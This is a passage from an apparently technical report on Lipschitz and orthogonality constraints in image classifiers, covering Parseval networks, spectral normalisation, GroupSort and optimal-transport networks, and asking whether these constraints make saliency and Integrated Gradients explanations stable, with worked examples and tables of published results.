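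## How do spectral and orthogonality constraints work, and are the resulting explanations stable?

Unlike an attribution penalty, a global Lipschitz constraint makes no reference to explanations, so whether it stabilises them needs separate evidence.

### Why each layer should have norm one

The constants of successive layers multiply because each layer stretches what the last one passes on. If a layer $f$ has constant $K_f$ and the next layer $g$ has constant $K_g$, then

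$$\|g(f(u))-g(f(v))\|\le K_g\,\|f(u)-f(v)\|\le K_gK_f\,\|u-v\|,$$

and the same step extends to any number of layers. Small departures from one therefore build up quickly. Fifty layers with constant 1.1 give a bound of about 117, and fifty with constant 0.9 shrink every difference to at most 0.5% of its original size. If every layer has constant one, so does the bound for the whole network. A designer who wants a different constant $L$ can multiply the final output by $L$.

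A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, which can raise its Lipschitz constant. If $g$ has constant one, $x+g(x)$ can have constant two. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) replaced the sum with a weighted average, $\alpha x+(1-\alpha)g(x)$, where $\alpha$ is learned during training. This keeps the constant at one.

Limiting only the largest singular value of each weight matrix is enough to make a network 1-Lipschitz, but it can leave the network's slope far below the permitted limit. The matrices $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ both have spectral norm one, yet applying them in turn halves every input. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if a norm-constrained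 network has a gradient of length one almost everywhere, all the singular values of every weight matrix can be set to one without changing the function the network computes. Requiring orthogonality therefore rules out none of these functions.

### Penalties, reparameterisations and optimisers

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) groups methods for enforcing Lipschitz constraints by whether they act through the loss, the layer's parameters or the optimiser.

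Parseval networks use a penalty. For a square weight matrix $W$, the term $\frac{\beta}{2}\|W^\top W-I\|^2$ is zero only when $W$ is orthogonal. Minimising it fully after every weight update would take too long, so Cisse and colleagues take a single gradient step:

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta WW^\top W.$$

This step changes each singular value $s$ to $s+\beta s(1-s^2)$. With $\beta=0.5$, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, and a second step would bring it to 0.995. But the next ordinary update moves the weights away, so the singular values stay near one without reaching it. Parseval networks matched the best accuracy of their time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and resisted adversarial examples better than ordinary networks, but the method controls their Lipschitz constant only approximately.

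In a reparameterisation, gradient descent adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and the layer applies $W=\Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ produces only permitted matrices. The simplest choice is spectral normalisation, which divides $\theta$ by its spectral norm. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), by Miyato and colleagues, estimates that norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by $\theta^\top$ and then by $\theta$, rescaling it to length one each time, so that it turns towards the direction $\theta$ stretches most. One round per weight update was enough in their experiments because each round starts from the vector the last one produced.

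Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, as Brau and colleagues warn, so the normalised layer's norm can slightly exceed 1. For example, with the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ and the starting direction $(1,1)$, one round gives an estimate of 2.96 instead of 3, and dividing by it leaves a layer with norm 1.013. If fifty layers had the same error, the bound for the network would be 1.95 instead of 1. More rounds reduce the error, and the related Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the norm from above.

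Other choices of $\Phi$ produce orthogonal matrices directly. The Cayley transform first forms $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top=-A$, and then computes

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

For any vector $w$, skew-symmetry makes $w^\top Aw$ zero, so $(I-A)w$ and $(I+A)w$ have the same length, $\sqrt{\|w\|^2+\|Aw\|^2}$. Setting $w=(I+A)^{-1}v$ shows that $Wv$ is exactly as long as $v$. For example,

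$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

whose rows have length one and are perpendicular. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot reach orthogonal matrices that have $-1$ as an eigenvalue, such as a reflection. To apply the transform to a convolution, the layer moves to the frequency domain, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. That requires a Fourier transform and its inverse every time the layer runs, including after training.

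Björck orthogonalisation instead repeats the Parseval step with $\beta=0.5$ until the matrix is close to orthogonal. Anil and colleagues ran two or three repetitions per forward pass during training and at least fifteen at the end. Unlike in Parseval networks, they apply the procedure inside the network and differentiate through it, so the gradients include the effect of the correction.

An optimiser can also keep the weights orthogonal without any transformation inside the layer. Suppose the weight matrix is a rotation of the plane. The only permitted change is a change of angle, but an ordinary gradient step would usually stretch the matrix as well. With $G$ for the gradient of the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size, the optimiser removes the stretching part and moves along the curve of rotations:

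$$W\leftarrow W\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,(W^\top G-G^\top W)\Big).$$

The matrix in the brackets is skew-symmetric, and the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the product is orthogonal too. Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt, a 2026 architecture, avoids convolution kernels by combining orthogonal matrices with shifts of the image.

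| Method | Singular values it controls | Is the constraint exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | All, pulled towards one | No |
| Spectral normalisation with power iteration | Only the largest | No, the norm can slightly exceed one |
| Björck orthogonalisation | All | Nearly, after enough repetitions |
| Cayley transform | All | Yes, up to rounding |
| Matrix exponential, $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$ | All | Yes for matrices; the version for convolutions cuts off an infinite series |
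| Orthogonality-preserving optimiser | All | Yes for matrices, up to rounding |

All of these methods assume that a layer has a finite Lipschitz constant to control. A transformer's standard attention layer has none, because it multiplies functions of the input together, and its slope, like that of $x^2$, grows without bound. Researchers have proposed Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

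### What ReLU does to the gradient

Orthogonal weights preserve the length of the gradient, but the activations between them may not. During the backward pass, ReLU sets the gradient entry of every inactive unit to zero. Larger weights elsewhere can compensate for this loss in an ordinary network, but a norm constraint rules them out.

For example, an unconstrained network can compute the absolute value function as $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with first-layer weights $(1,-1)$ and second-layer weights $(1,1)$. Both layers have norm $\sqrt2$. Scaling each to norm one turns the output into $|x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network of plain layers has norm-one layers and a gradient of length one almost everywhere, it must be linear, so no other arrangement of these layers can represent $|x|$ exactly. The result holds for ReLU and any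 other 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each number separately and never decreases.

GroupSort replaces ReLU. It divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts the numbers in each group. With groups of two, GroupSort turns the pair $(3,-1)$ into $(-1,3)$, whereas ReLU turns it into $(3,0)$. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. It also solves the absolute value problem. The first layer computes $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(-|x|,|x|)/\sqrt2$, and weights of $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ turn this into $|x|$.

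The difference also appeared in trained networks. When Anil and colleagues allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10 on MNIST, the ReLU network reached only about 8, while the GroupSort network came much closer to the limit. They also trained small networks to estimate the distance between real and generated MNIST digits. These estimates are lower bounds, so higher is better. ReLU with spectral normalisation reached 0.95. Replacing only ReLU, with pairwise sorting, raised this to 1.36. Replacing only the normalisation, with orthogonalised weights, raised it to 1.40. Making both changes raised it to 2.16.

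Residual connections can also avoid this problem. Brau and colleagues describe a residual layer that subtracts a scaled ReLU term from its input. In its simplest one-dimensional form, the layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, whose slope has magnitude one everywhere except at zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The weakness that Anil and colleagues found is therefore specific to ReLU in plain stacks of layers.

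### From the margin to a certificate

A known Lipschitz constant gives a certificate for the predicted class. Let $F$ give one score per class and have constant $L$, and let $y$ be the highest-scoring class. The gap between $F_y$ and a rival score $F_j$ is the dot product of $F$ with a vector that has $1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves $F$ by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so it changes the gap by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. The prediction cannot change while

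$$\|\delta\|<\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives three classes the scores 2.0, 1.3 and 0.4, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is $0.7/\sqrt2\approx0.49$. The calculation takes one forward pass. For a binary classifier that predicts the sign of a single score $f(x)$, the radius is $|f(x)|/L$, without the $\sqrt2$.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues show that an ordinary ResNet's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24. The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a confident mistake also receives a large radius.

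The certificate is also only as reliable as the value of $L$ and the code that computes it. If the estimate of $L$ is too low, the radius is too large. Brau and colleagues cite a formal check of one published certifier that found serious flaws. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though a larger share had adversarial examples within that radius.

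A 1-Lipschitz network may still have tiny margins and therefore useless certificates, so designers usually choose a loss that rewards large margins, which often lowers accuracy somewhat. One such loss also affects the saliency map.

### A loss from optimal transport

*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) studies the explanations of networks trained with both the constraint and a loss from optimal transport. Optimal transport looks for the way to move one distribution of points onto another that minimizes the average distance travelled. This minimum equals the largest gap in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two distributions, a classical result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality.

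Write $\mu$ for the distribution of images with label $y=1$ and $\nu$ for those with label $y=-1$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;m-y f(x))\big].$$

The first two terms push the average scores of the two classes apart, and the Lipschitz constraint keeps the gap from growing without limit. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises images that the network misclassifies or classifies correctly with a score below $m$ in absolute value. Serrurier and colleagues call a 1-Lipschitz network trained with this loss an optimal transport neural network, or OTNN.

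Their theorems concern the optimal function $f^*$. The transport plan pairs an image $x$ from one class with a counterpart $z$ from the other, and $f^*$ satisfies $|f^*(x)-f^*(z)|=\|x-z\|$. Its score therefore changes at the maximum permitted rate all the way from $x$ to $z$. This forces the gradient at $x$ to have length one and to lie along the line between them, so

$$z=x-t\,\nabla f^*(x)$$

for some number $t$. If there is a gap between the two classes and $m$ is small enough for that gap, a second result shows that $x-f^*(x)\nabla f^*(x)$ lies on the decision boundary. No nearer point can lie there, because $|f^*(x)|$ is already a certified radius. The gradient therefore gives the direction of the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and the score gives its size.

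For example, suppose each class has one point, with the positive class at $(3,4)$ and the negative class at $(0,0)$, which are 5 apart, and let $m=1$. One optimal function is $f(x)=0.6x_1+0.8x_2-2.5$. At $(3,4)$ the score is 2.5 and the gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$. Moving 2.5 units from there against the gradient reaches the boundary at $(1.5,2)$, and moving 5 units reaches the negative class at $(0,0)$.

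In an ordinary network, the gradient and the nearest adversarial example it leads to often look like noise. In an ideal OTNN, the gradient points towards the image's counterpart in the other class. Serrurier and colleagues therefore interpret the saliency map as a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Changing face photographs far enough along the gradient closed open mouths and added moustaches.

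The theorems assume two classes and a perfectly optimal function, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and training finds only an approximate solution. The counterfactual images for ImageNet were much less convincing. The theorems also do not limit how fast the counterpart changes from one image to the next, so a gradient that points to the right counterpart at each image could still turn sharply between neighbouring images.

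### How stable were the maps?

Serrurier and colleagues compared OTNNs with ordinary networks on Fashion-MNIST, CelebA (celebrity photographs labelled with features such as hats and moustaches), a set of cat and dog photographs, and ImageNet. They used VGG-style convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, and ResNet-50 for the larger images. Each OTNN had about as many layers and neurons as the ordinary network it was compared with. The ordinary networks used ReLU, batch normalisation and a cross-entropy loss. The OTNNs used GroupSort with groups of two, spectral normalisation followed by Björck orthogonalisation, and the transport loss. For data with more than two classes, the loss trained one score per class against the rest and gave more weight to the highest-scoring wrong classes.

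Instability was measured as one minus the Spearman rank correlation between the explanation maps of an image and a nearby image. A score of 0 means all pixels keep their rank, and 1 means the two rankings are uncorrelated.

| Dataset | Saliency map, OTNN | Saliency map, ordinary | IG, OTNN | IG, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| CelebA | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
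| Cats and dogs | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The OTNN was more stable in every comparison, including those with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. But on ImageNet, the average rank correlation rose only from 0.26 to 0.40, so most of the instability remained. Serrurier and colleagues also took the absolute value of each gradient entry before ranking the pixels, so the score doesn't measure changes of sign in the saliency map.

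For each image, Serrurier and colleagues drew random neighbours from a ball of radius 0.3, or 0.15 for the two datasets of larger photographs, and averaged the results. They did not search for the neighbour whose map differed most. The OTNN figures therefore show less sensitivity to random noise, and random noise is a weaker test than the deliberate attacks used to test the attribution penalties.

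The CelebA figures are also limited to the moustache label, which applies to about 4% of the training images. The ordinary network recognised 47% of the moustaches and correctly rejected 99% of the faces without one. The OTNN recognised 86% but correctly rejected only 76%. The two networks made very different decisions, so stability may not be the only reason their maps differ.

### Fidelity, human judgement and cost

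To test whether the maps describe the network, Serrurier and colleagues blanked out random groups of image regions and correlated the fall in the class score with the total attribution of each group. When they replaced the regions with random noise, the saliency map's correlation on ImageNet was a modest 0.240 for the OTNN and 0.004 for the ordinary network. On CelebA the correlations were 0.244 and 0.052, but on cats and dogs they were only 0.091 and 0.080. The OTNN's saliency map also scored higher than every attribution method they tried on the ordinary networks.

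Other tests of fidelity gave a less clear advantage. The removal test deletes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and tracks how quickly the score falls. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order. In the removal test on CelebA, the saliency map ranked second of six attribution methods for the OTNN and first for the ordinary network. In the insertion test, it ranked last for both. Serrurier and colleagues suspect that the blank starting image biases these tests, especially for 1-Lipschitz networks.

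The most striking result concerns how closely saliency maps agree with people. In the ClickMe dataset, participants marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that mattered for recognising the object. The alignment score is the rank correlation between these marks and the saliency map, divided by the typical agreement between people.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Alignment with people |
|---|---|---|
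| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| OTNN | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Larger OTNN | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The OTNNs' explanations matched people's marks more closely than those of a network trained specifically to match them. Adversarial training did not improve agreement over the ordinary ResNet-50. The score measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since people's marks don't show what the network uses, but the gap is large.

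OTNNs and adversarial training came out much closer together in a test on BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image contains a digit and a second block that carries no information about the class. Of the 2.5% of pixels with the highest attribution, 43.8% fell in the uninformative block for an ordinary network, and less than 1% for both the OTNN and an adversarially trained network. For the top 30% of pixels, the shares were 48.4% for the ordinary network, 32.9% for the OTNN and 29.9% for the adversarially trained network, which slightly favours adversarial training. Serrurier and colleagues took the figures for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks from an earlier study, so small differences may reflect the set-up.

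The stability and alignment came with lower accuracy and slower training. On ImageNet, the OTNN reached 67% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Doubling the number of parameters to 50 million raised the OTNN's accuracy to 70%. The gap was smaller on easier data, at 96% against 98% for cats and dogs and no measurable difference on Fashion-MNIST. OTNNs took three to six times longer to train, but they run at a similar speed once trained.

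### Is it the constraint or the loss?

The experiments cannot separate the effects of weights, activation, normalisation and loss, because the OTNNs differed from the ordinary networks in all four at once. The theorems suggest that the loss is important. A 1-Lipschitz constraint limits the gradient's length to at most one but doesn't restrict its direction, which the transport loss ties to a counterpart in the other class.

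A full experiment would vary both the Lipschitz constraint and the loss, but one of the four combinations is impossible because a network without the constraint could lower the transport loss without limit by scaling up its scores. The informative comparison is therefore between 1-Lipschitz networks trained with the transport loss and identical ones trained with another loss.

Before the OTNN, Anil and colleagues found a hint that the constraint helps by itself. They compared images of the input gradients of an MNIST classifier with constrained weights and an ordinary one. The constrained network's gradients were visibly clearer, without any adversarial training. They judged this by eye and did not measure stability.

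Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measured a different kind of stability, that of explanations across networks trained on different data. They divided CIFAR-10 into five parts, trained five networks that each left out a different part, and compared the networks' maps for the same image. Their MeGe score is high when two networks that both classify an image correctly also explain it similarly. Their ReCo score is high when the maps differ more between a correct and an incorrect network than between two correct ones, and it ranges from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation).

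| Attribution method | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Gradient maps improved greatly, while Grad-CAM, a type of class activation map, barely changed and its variant Grad-CAM++ got worse. ART had shown a similar contrast. MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++.

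Serrurier and colleagues say that these networks were not OTNNs, in which case the result would support using the constraint even without the transport loss. But Fel and colleagues do not state the loss they used, and the architectures also differed. The 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers and one dense layer, and a small network may reach the same solution more reliably than a ResNet-18 whatever its Lipschitz constant. All the networks reached about 78% accuracy, which is low for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

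Agreement between the explanations of separately trained networks also differs from agreement between one network's explanations of neighbouring inputs. Five linear classifiers with unrelated weights would each give the same saliency map for every image, but the maps would differ completely between classifiers. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), repeats the finding and describes the explanations of 1-Lipschitz networks as more stable, but "stable" there means that they change less when the network is retrained on different data, not when the image is perturbed.

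## Does a limit on output change guarantee a stable explanation?

A limit on output change does not guarantee a stable explanation. A Lipschitz constant limits the size of the gradient, but an explanation is stable only if the gradient changes slowly from one input to the next. Serrurier and colleagues found that the explanation maps of their OTNNs changed less than those of ordinary networks, but the constraint alone does not ensure this.

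### A 1-Lipschitz function whose explanation flips

A two-feature example constructed for this report shows that a limit on output change does not guarantee a stable explanation. The function $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ is 1-Lipschitz, because the maximum cannot change by more than the larger of the changes in its two inputs. Its output is 1 at both $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1)$, which are about 0.014 apart.

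At the first input, $x_1$ is larger, so only $x_1$ affects the output and the gradient is $(1,0)$. At the second input, the gradient is $(0,1)$. IG with a zero baseline also flips. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,\,0.99)$, $x_1$ is the larger feature, so it receives the full credit of 1. On the line to $(0.99,\,1)$, $x_2$ receives the full credit.

The change in the gradient has length 1.41, a hundred times the distance between the inputs. For the inputs $(1,\,1-t)$ and $(1-t,\,1)$, this ratio is $1/t$, which grows without limit as $t$ shrinks. The constant $L$ only implies that each gradient has length at most $L$, so two gradients differ by at most $2L$, and this bound does not shrink as the inputs get closer.

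1-Lipschitz networks routinely compute maxima like this one. A GroupSort layer sorts the pair $(x_1,x_2)$, and output weights of $(0,1)$ then pick out the larger number. Every singular value in this small network equals one, so it satisfies even the orthogonality constraint. As Anil and colleagues point out, GroupSort's matrix of derivatives is always a permutation matrix. When two numbers in a group swap order, the layer therefore switches to a different permutation and sends the gradient to different features. If a network's gradient has length one everywhere, which is the ideal in the theory of OTNNs, the gradient can change only in direction.

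Moving from one input to the other also leaves the output unchanged, so no limit on output change could have ruled it out. Ghorbani and colleagues tested trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, measuring the angle between the direction that changes the class score fastest and the direction that changes the saliency map fastest. They concluded that fragility of the prediction and fragility of the saliency map can be orthogonal.

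### Smoothing the corner

The trouble comes from the corner where $x_1=x_2$. A log-sum-exp rounds it off:

$$f_\beta(x)=\frac1\beta\log\big(e^{\beta x_1}+e^{\beta x_2}\big)$$

The sharpness $\beta$ sets how closely $f_\beta$ follows the maximum. With $\beta=10$, the two functions never differ by more than 0.07. The two components of the gradient of $f_\beta$ are positive and add up to 1, so the gradient's length is at most 1 and $f_\beta$ is 1-Lipschitz for every $\beta$.

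At $(1,\,0.99)$ with $\beta=10$ the gradient is $(0.525,\,0.475)$, and at $(0.99,\,1)$ it is $(0.475,\,0.525)$. The gradient moves by only 0.07, a twentieth of the change for the plain maximum, and zero-baseline IG moves by 0.04. The Lipschitz constant is the same as before, but the curvature has changed and is at most $\beta/2=5$ for this function. With $\beta=1000$ the curvature near the tie is much higher, and the gradient flips almost completely again.

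*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states a theorem that seems to bound the Lipschitz constant of a model's saliency map by a fixed multiple of the model's local Lipschitz constant $L$. The family $f_\beta$ shows that no such multiple exists, since it keeps $L\le1$ while the gradient's Lipschitz constant, $\beta/2$, can be arbitrarily large. The proof arrives at $2L$ divided by the distance between the two inputs, which is the earlier $2L$ bound in another form and is vacuous for close inputs. A later theorem in the same paper uses the right quantity, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in absolute value.

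Ghorbani and colleagues proposed, in an appendix, limiting the Lipschitz constant of the gradient itself. They estimate it from the spectral norms of the weights and the Lipschitz constant of the activation's derivative, and they call the calculation suggestive. However, it wrongly assumes that the Lipschitz constant of a product of functions is the product of their constants. For example, $x$ has constant 1, but $x\cdot x$ has no finite global constant. The estimate would also be infinite for ReLU and GroupSort, whose derivatives are discontinuous. So spectral norms matter for stable gradients, but the activation must also be smooth.

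### Explanations that the constant does stabilise

Some attribution methods never look at the gradient at a single point, and for these a Lipschitz constant gives a real guarantee.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is one. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that if the gradient is never longer than $L$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the SmoothGrad map changes at a rate of at most a constant times $L/\sigma$. Two nearby inputs have nearly the same cloud of noisy copies. The shared part of the clouds contributes equally to both averages, and a gradient in the remainder can contribute at most $L$. Working the argument through here gives

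$$\|\mathrm{SG}(x)-\mathrm{SG}(x')\|\;\le\;0.80\,\frac{L}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

(The constant is larger than the published one because the published proof drops a factor of 2.) Agarwal and colleagues show that a variant of LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs at noisy copies of the input, gives the same map as SmoothGrad on average, so the guarantee applies to it too. Both results describe an average over infinitely many copies. The number of copies SmoothGrad needs to come within $\epsilon$ of that average grows with $(L/\epsilon)^2$, so a smaller $L$ also reduces the number of copies needed.

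The guarantee is weak at the scale of real attacks. On MNIST, where each of the 784 pixels may change by 0.3, the perturbed image can be as far as $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$ from the original. Any two gradients of a 1-Lipschitz network differ by at most 2, so the bound is informative only when it is below 2, which would require a noise level $\sigma$ above 3.3. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide the digit.

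A limit on output change is better suited to removal-based methods, which score a feature by how much the output changes when the feature is removed. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that if the model is Lipschitz, these scores change at most in proportion to the change in the input. It contrasts this with gradient-based attributions, which need a Lipschitz gradient. In the simplest case, occlusion, the score is $f(x)$ minus the output with feature $i$ set to zero. If the input moves by $\delta$, each output moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so the score moves by at most $2L\|\delta\|$. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added, obey a similar limit.

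The table shows each method's results on the two inputs, all calculated for this report. "Smooth maximum" is the log-sum-exp with $\beta=10$, and SmoothGrad uses $\sigma=0.1$.

| Function and attribution | At (1, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1) | Length of change | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| Maximum, IG from zero | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
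| Smooth maximum, gradient | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.07 | 0.995 |
| Maximum, SmoothGrad | (0.528, 0.472) | (0.472, 0.528) | 0.08 | 0.994 |
| Maximum, occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.014 | 0 |
| Maximum, Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 | 1.000 |

The occlusion scores barely move, as guaranteed. But they were tiny to begin with, so after the usual rescaling for display, a user would see the highlight move from one feature to the other. The top feature also changes in every row, even where the cosine is near 1, because the two features are almost tied. A certificate for the top $k$ features therefore needs a clear gap between the $k$th and next-highest scores, as well as a limit on how fast the scores change.

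### What the constant guarantees about Integrated Gradients

A Lipschitz bound does cap the very quantity that IG-NORM penalises, the sum of absolute values in the IG of the loss from a training image $x$ to a neighbour $x'$. Each entry is a pixel's displacement times its average gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the products of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their lengths, so

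$$\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\;\le\;\int_0^1\sum_i|x'_i-x_i|\,\Big|\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_i}\Big|\,d\alpha\;\le\;\|x'-x\|_2\int_0^1\|\nabla\ell\|_2\,d\alpha\;\le\;L_\ell\,\|x'-x\|_2.$$

The gradients are taken along the line from $x$ to $x'$, and $L_\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The derivation is this report's own, though Chen and colleagues use a closely related inequality in the special case where a single gradient replaces the integral.

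To compute the cap for MNIST, we need $L_\ell$. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the class scores is $p-y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Its length is at most $\sqrt2$, so a 1-Lipschitz network has $L_\ell\le\sqrt2$. The distance is at most 8.4, as before, so the cap is $\sqrt2\times8.4\approx11.9$.

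IG-NORM training on MNIST stalled with this quantity between 10 and 20. A 1-Lipschitz network keeps it at or below 11.9 at every input, without any attribution term in its loss. It would usually be far lower, because reaching 11.9 requires the network to be certain of a wrong class all along the path. If the network gives the true class a probability of at least 0.9 along the path, the cap falls to 1.2. The same calculation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and Chen and colleagues' perturbation sizes, gives caps of 4.0 for Fashion-MNIST, 2.5 for GTSRB and 9.8 for Flower. Chen and colleagues say that their penalty was typically in the tens to hundreds at the end of training.

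However, the cap grows with the Lipschitz constant. Anil and colleagues allowed one MNIST classifier a constant of 10, which would give it a cap of 119, no improvement on what IG-NORM reached. A low cap may also reduce accuracy, so the comparison does not show that the constraint is the better choice.

### Why a small penalty can hide a large change

Neither the cap nor a successfully minimised penalty would make the displayed map stable, because the penalised quantity can differ from the change in the map, as it did for $x_1x_2$. The difference is far larger for the maximum function. The line from $(1,\,0.99)$ to $(0.99,\,1)$ crosses $x_1 = x_2$ at its midpoint. The gradient is nonzero only in $x_1$ on the first half and only in $x_2$ on the second, so IG from the first input to the second is $(-0.005,\,0.005)$. The absolute values sum to 0.01, which is under the cap of 0.014. But the maps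 computed from the zero baseline are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ respectively, and their absolute differences sum to 2, which is 200 times as large.

The baseline and the two inputs form a triangle. The attribution attack compares IG along the two sides that start at the baseline, while IG-NORM penalises IG along the short side that joins the inputs. The path from the baseline through the first input to the second gives an attribution of $(1,0)+(-0.005,\,0.005)=(0.995,\,0.005)$, while the straight path from the baseline to the second input gives $(0,1)$. Both attributions sum to 1, but the path determines how that total is divided between the features.

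A small value on the short side does guarantee, by completeness, that the loss itself hardly changes. This may partly explain why plain adversarial training achieved much of what IG-NORM did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### Dividing the output by ten

A Lipschitz constant can also fall while the explanations change only in scale. Dividing every class score by ten divides $L$ by ten, along with every entry of the saliency and IG maps of those scores. The ranking of the pixels and every stability measure that ignores scale stay the same. The predicted classes don't change, and the certified radii don't either, because the margin and $L$ shrink by the same factor.

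So the size of $L$ alone gives no information about whether a displayed map is stable. Scale does matter during training, because shrinking the scores raises the cross-entropy loss on correct predictions. If a two-class network separates its scores by 10, the loss on a correct prediction is about 0.00005. Dividing the scores by ten raises it to 0.31. A penalty on the size of attributions therefore can't shrink the scores without increasing this loss.

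The Hessian has the same defect as the gradient, because dividing the output by ten also divides the Hessian by ten. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. Multiplying this normalised curvature by the length of a small step gives approximately the largest change in the gradient relative to its own length. For the log-sum-exp at $(1,\,0.99)$, the normalised curvature is about 7, so the predicted relative change over a distance of 0.014 is 10%, which matches the actual change.

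Their measurements on CIFAR-100 show that in trained networks, too, the size of a gradient does not necessarily indicate how much it changes. They measured gradients of the loss and averaged over test images.

| ResNet-18 | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% |
| Low-curvature training | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% |

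The low-curvature network had slightly larger gradient norms than the ordinary network and about a quarter of its normalised curvature. It combined spectral normalisation with a smoother activation, so the lower curvature can't be attributed to spectral normalisation alone.

The bottom row is evidence to the contrary. A penalty on the gradient's length alone also cut normalised curvature by two thirds, which Srinivas and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that the loss is the cause. Cross-entropy is itself curved, and the curvature it adds depends on the gradients of the class scores. For a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, this contribution to the Hessian is at most $L^2/2$ (derived here from the formula that Wang and colleagues use). A Lipschitz constraint thus limits one source of curvature in the loss, but it does not limit the corners inside the network. With ReLU or GroupSort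 activations, those corners are the only source of instability in a saliency map of the raw class scores.

### What each approach controls

The methods differ in the quantity they act on and in where they act on it.

| Method | Controls directly | Where | Influences only indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constraint | Length of the gradient, change in the output | Every input | How the gradient turns, and so the gradient and IG maps |
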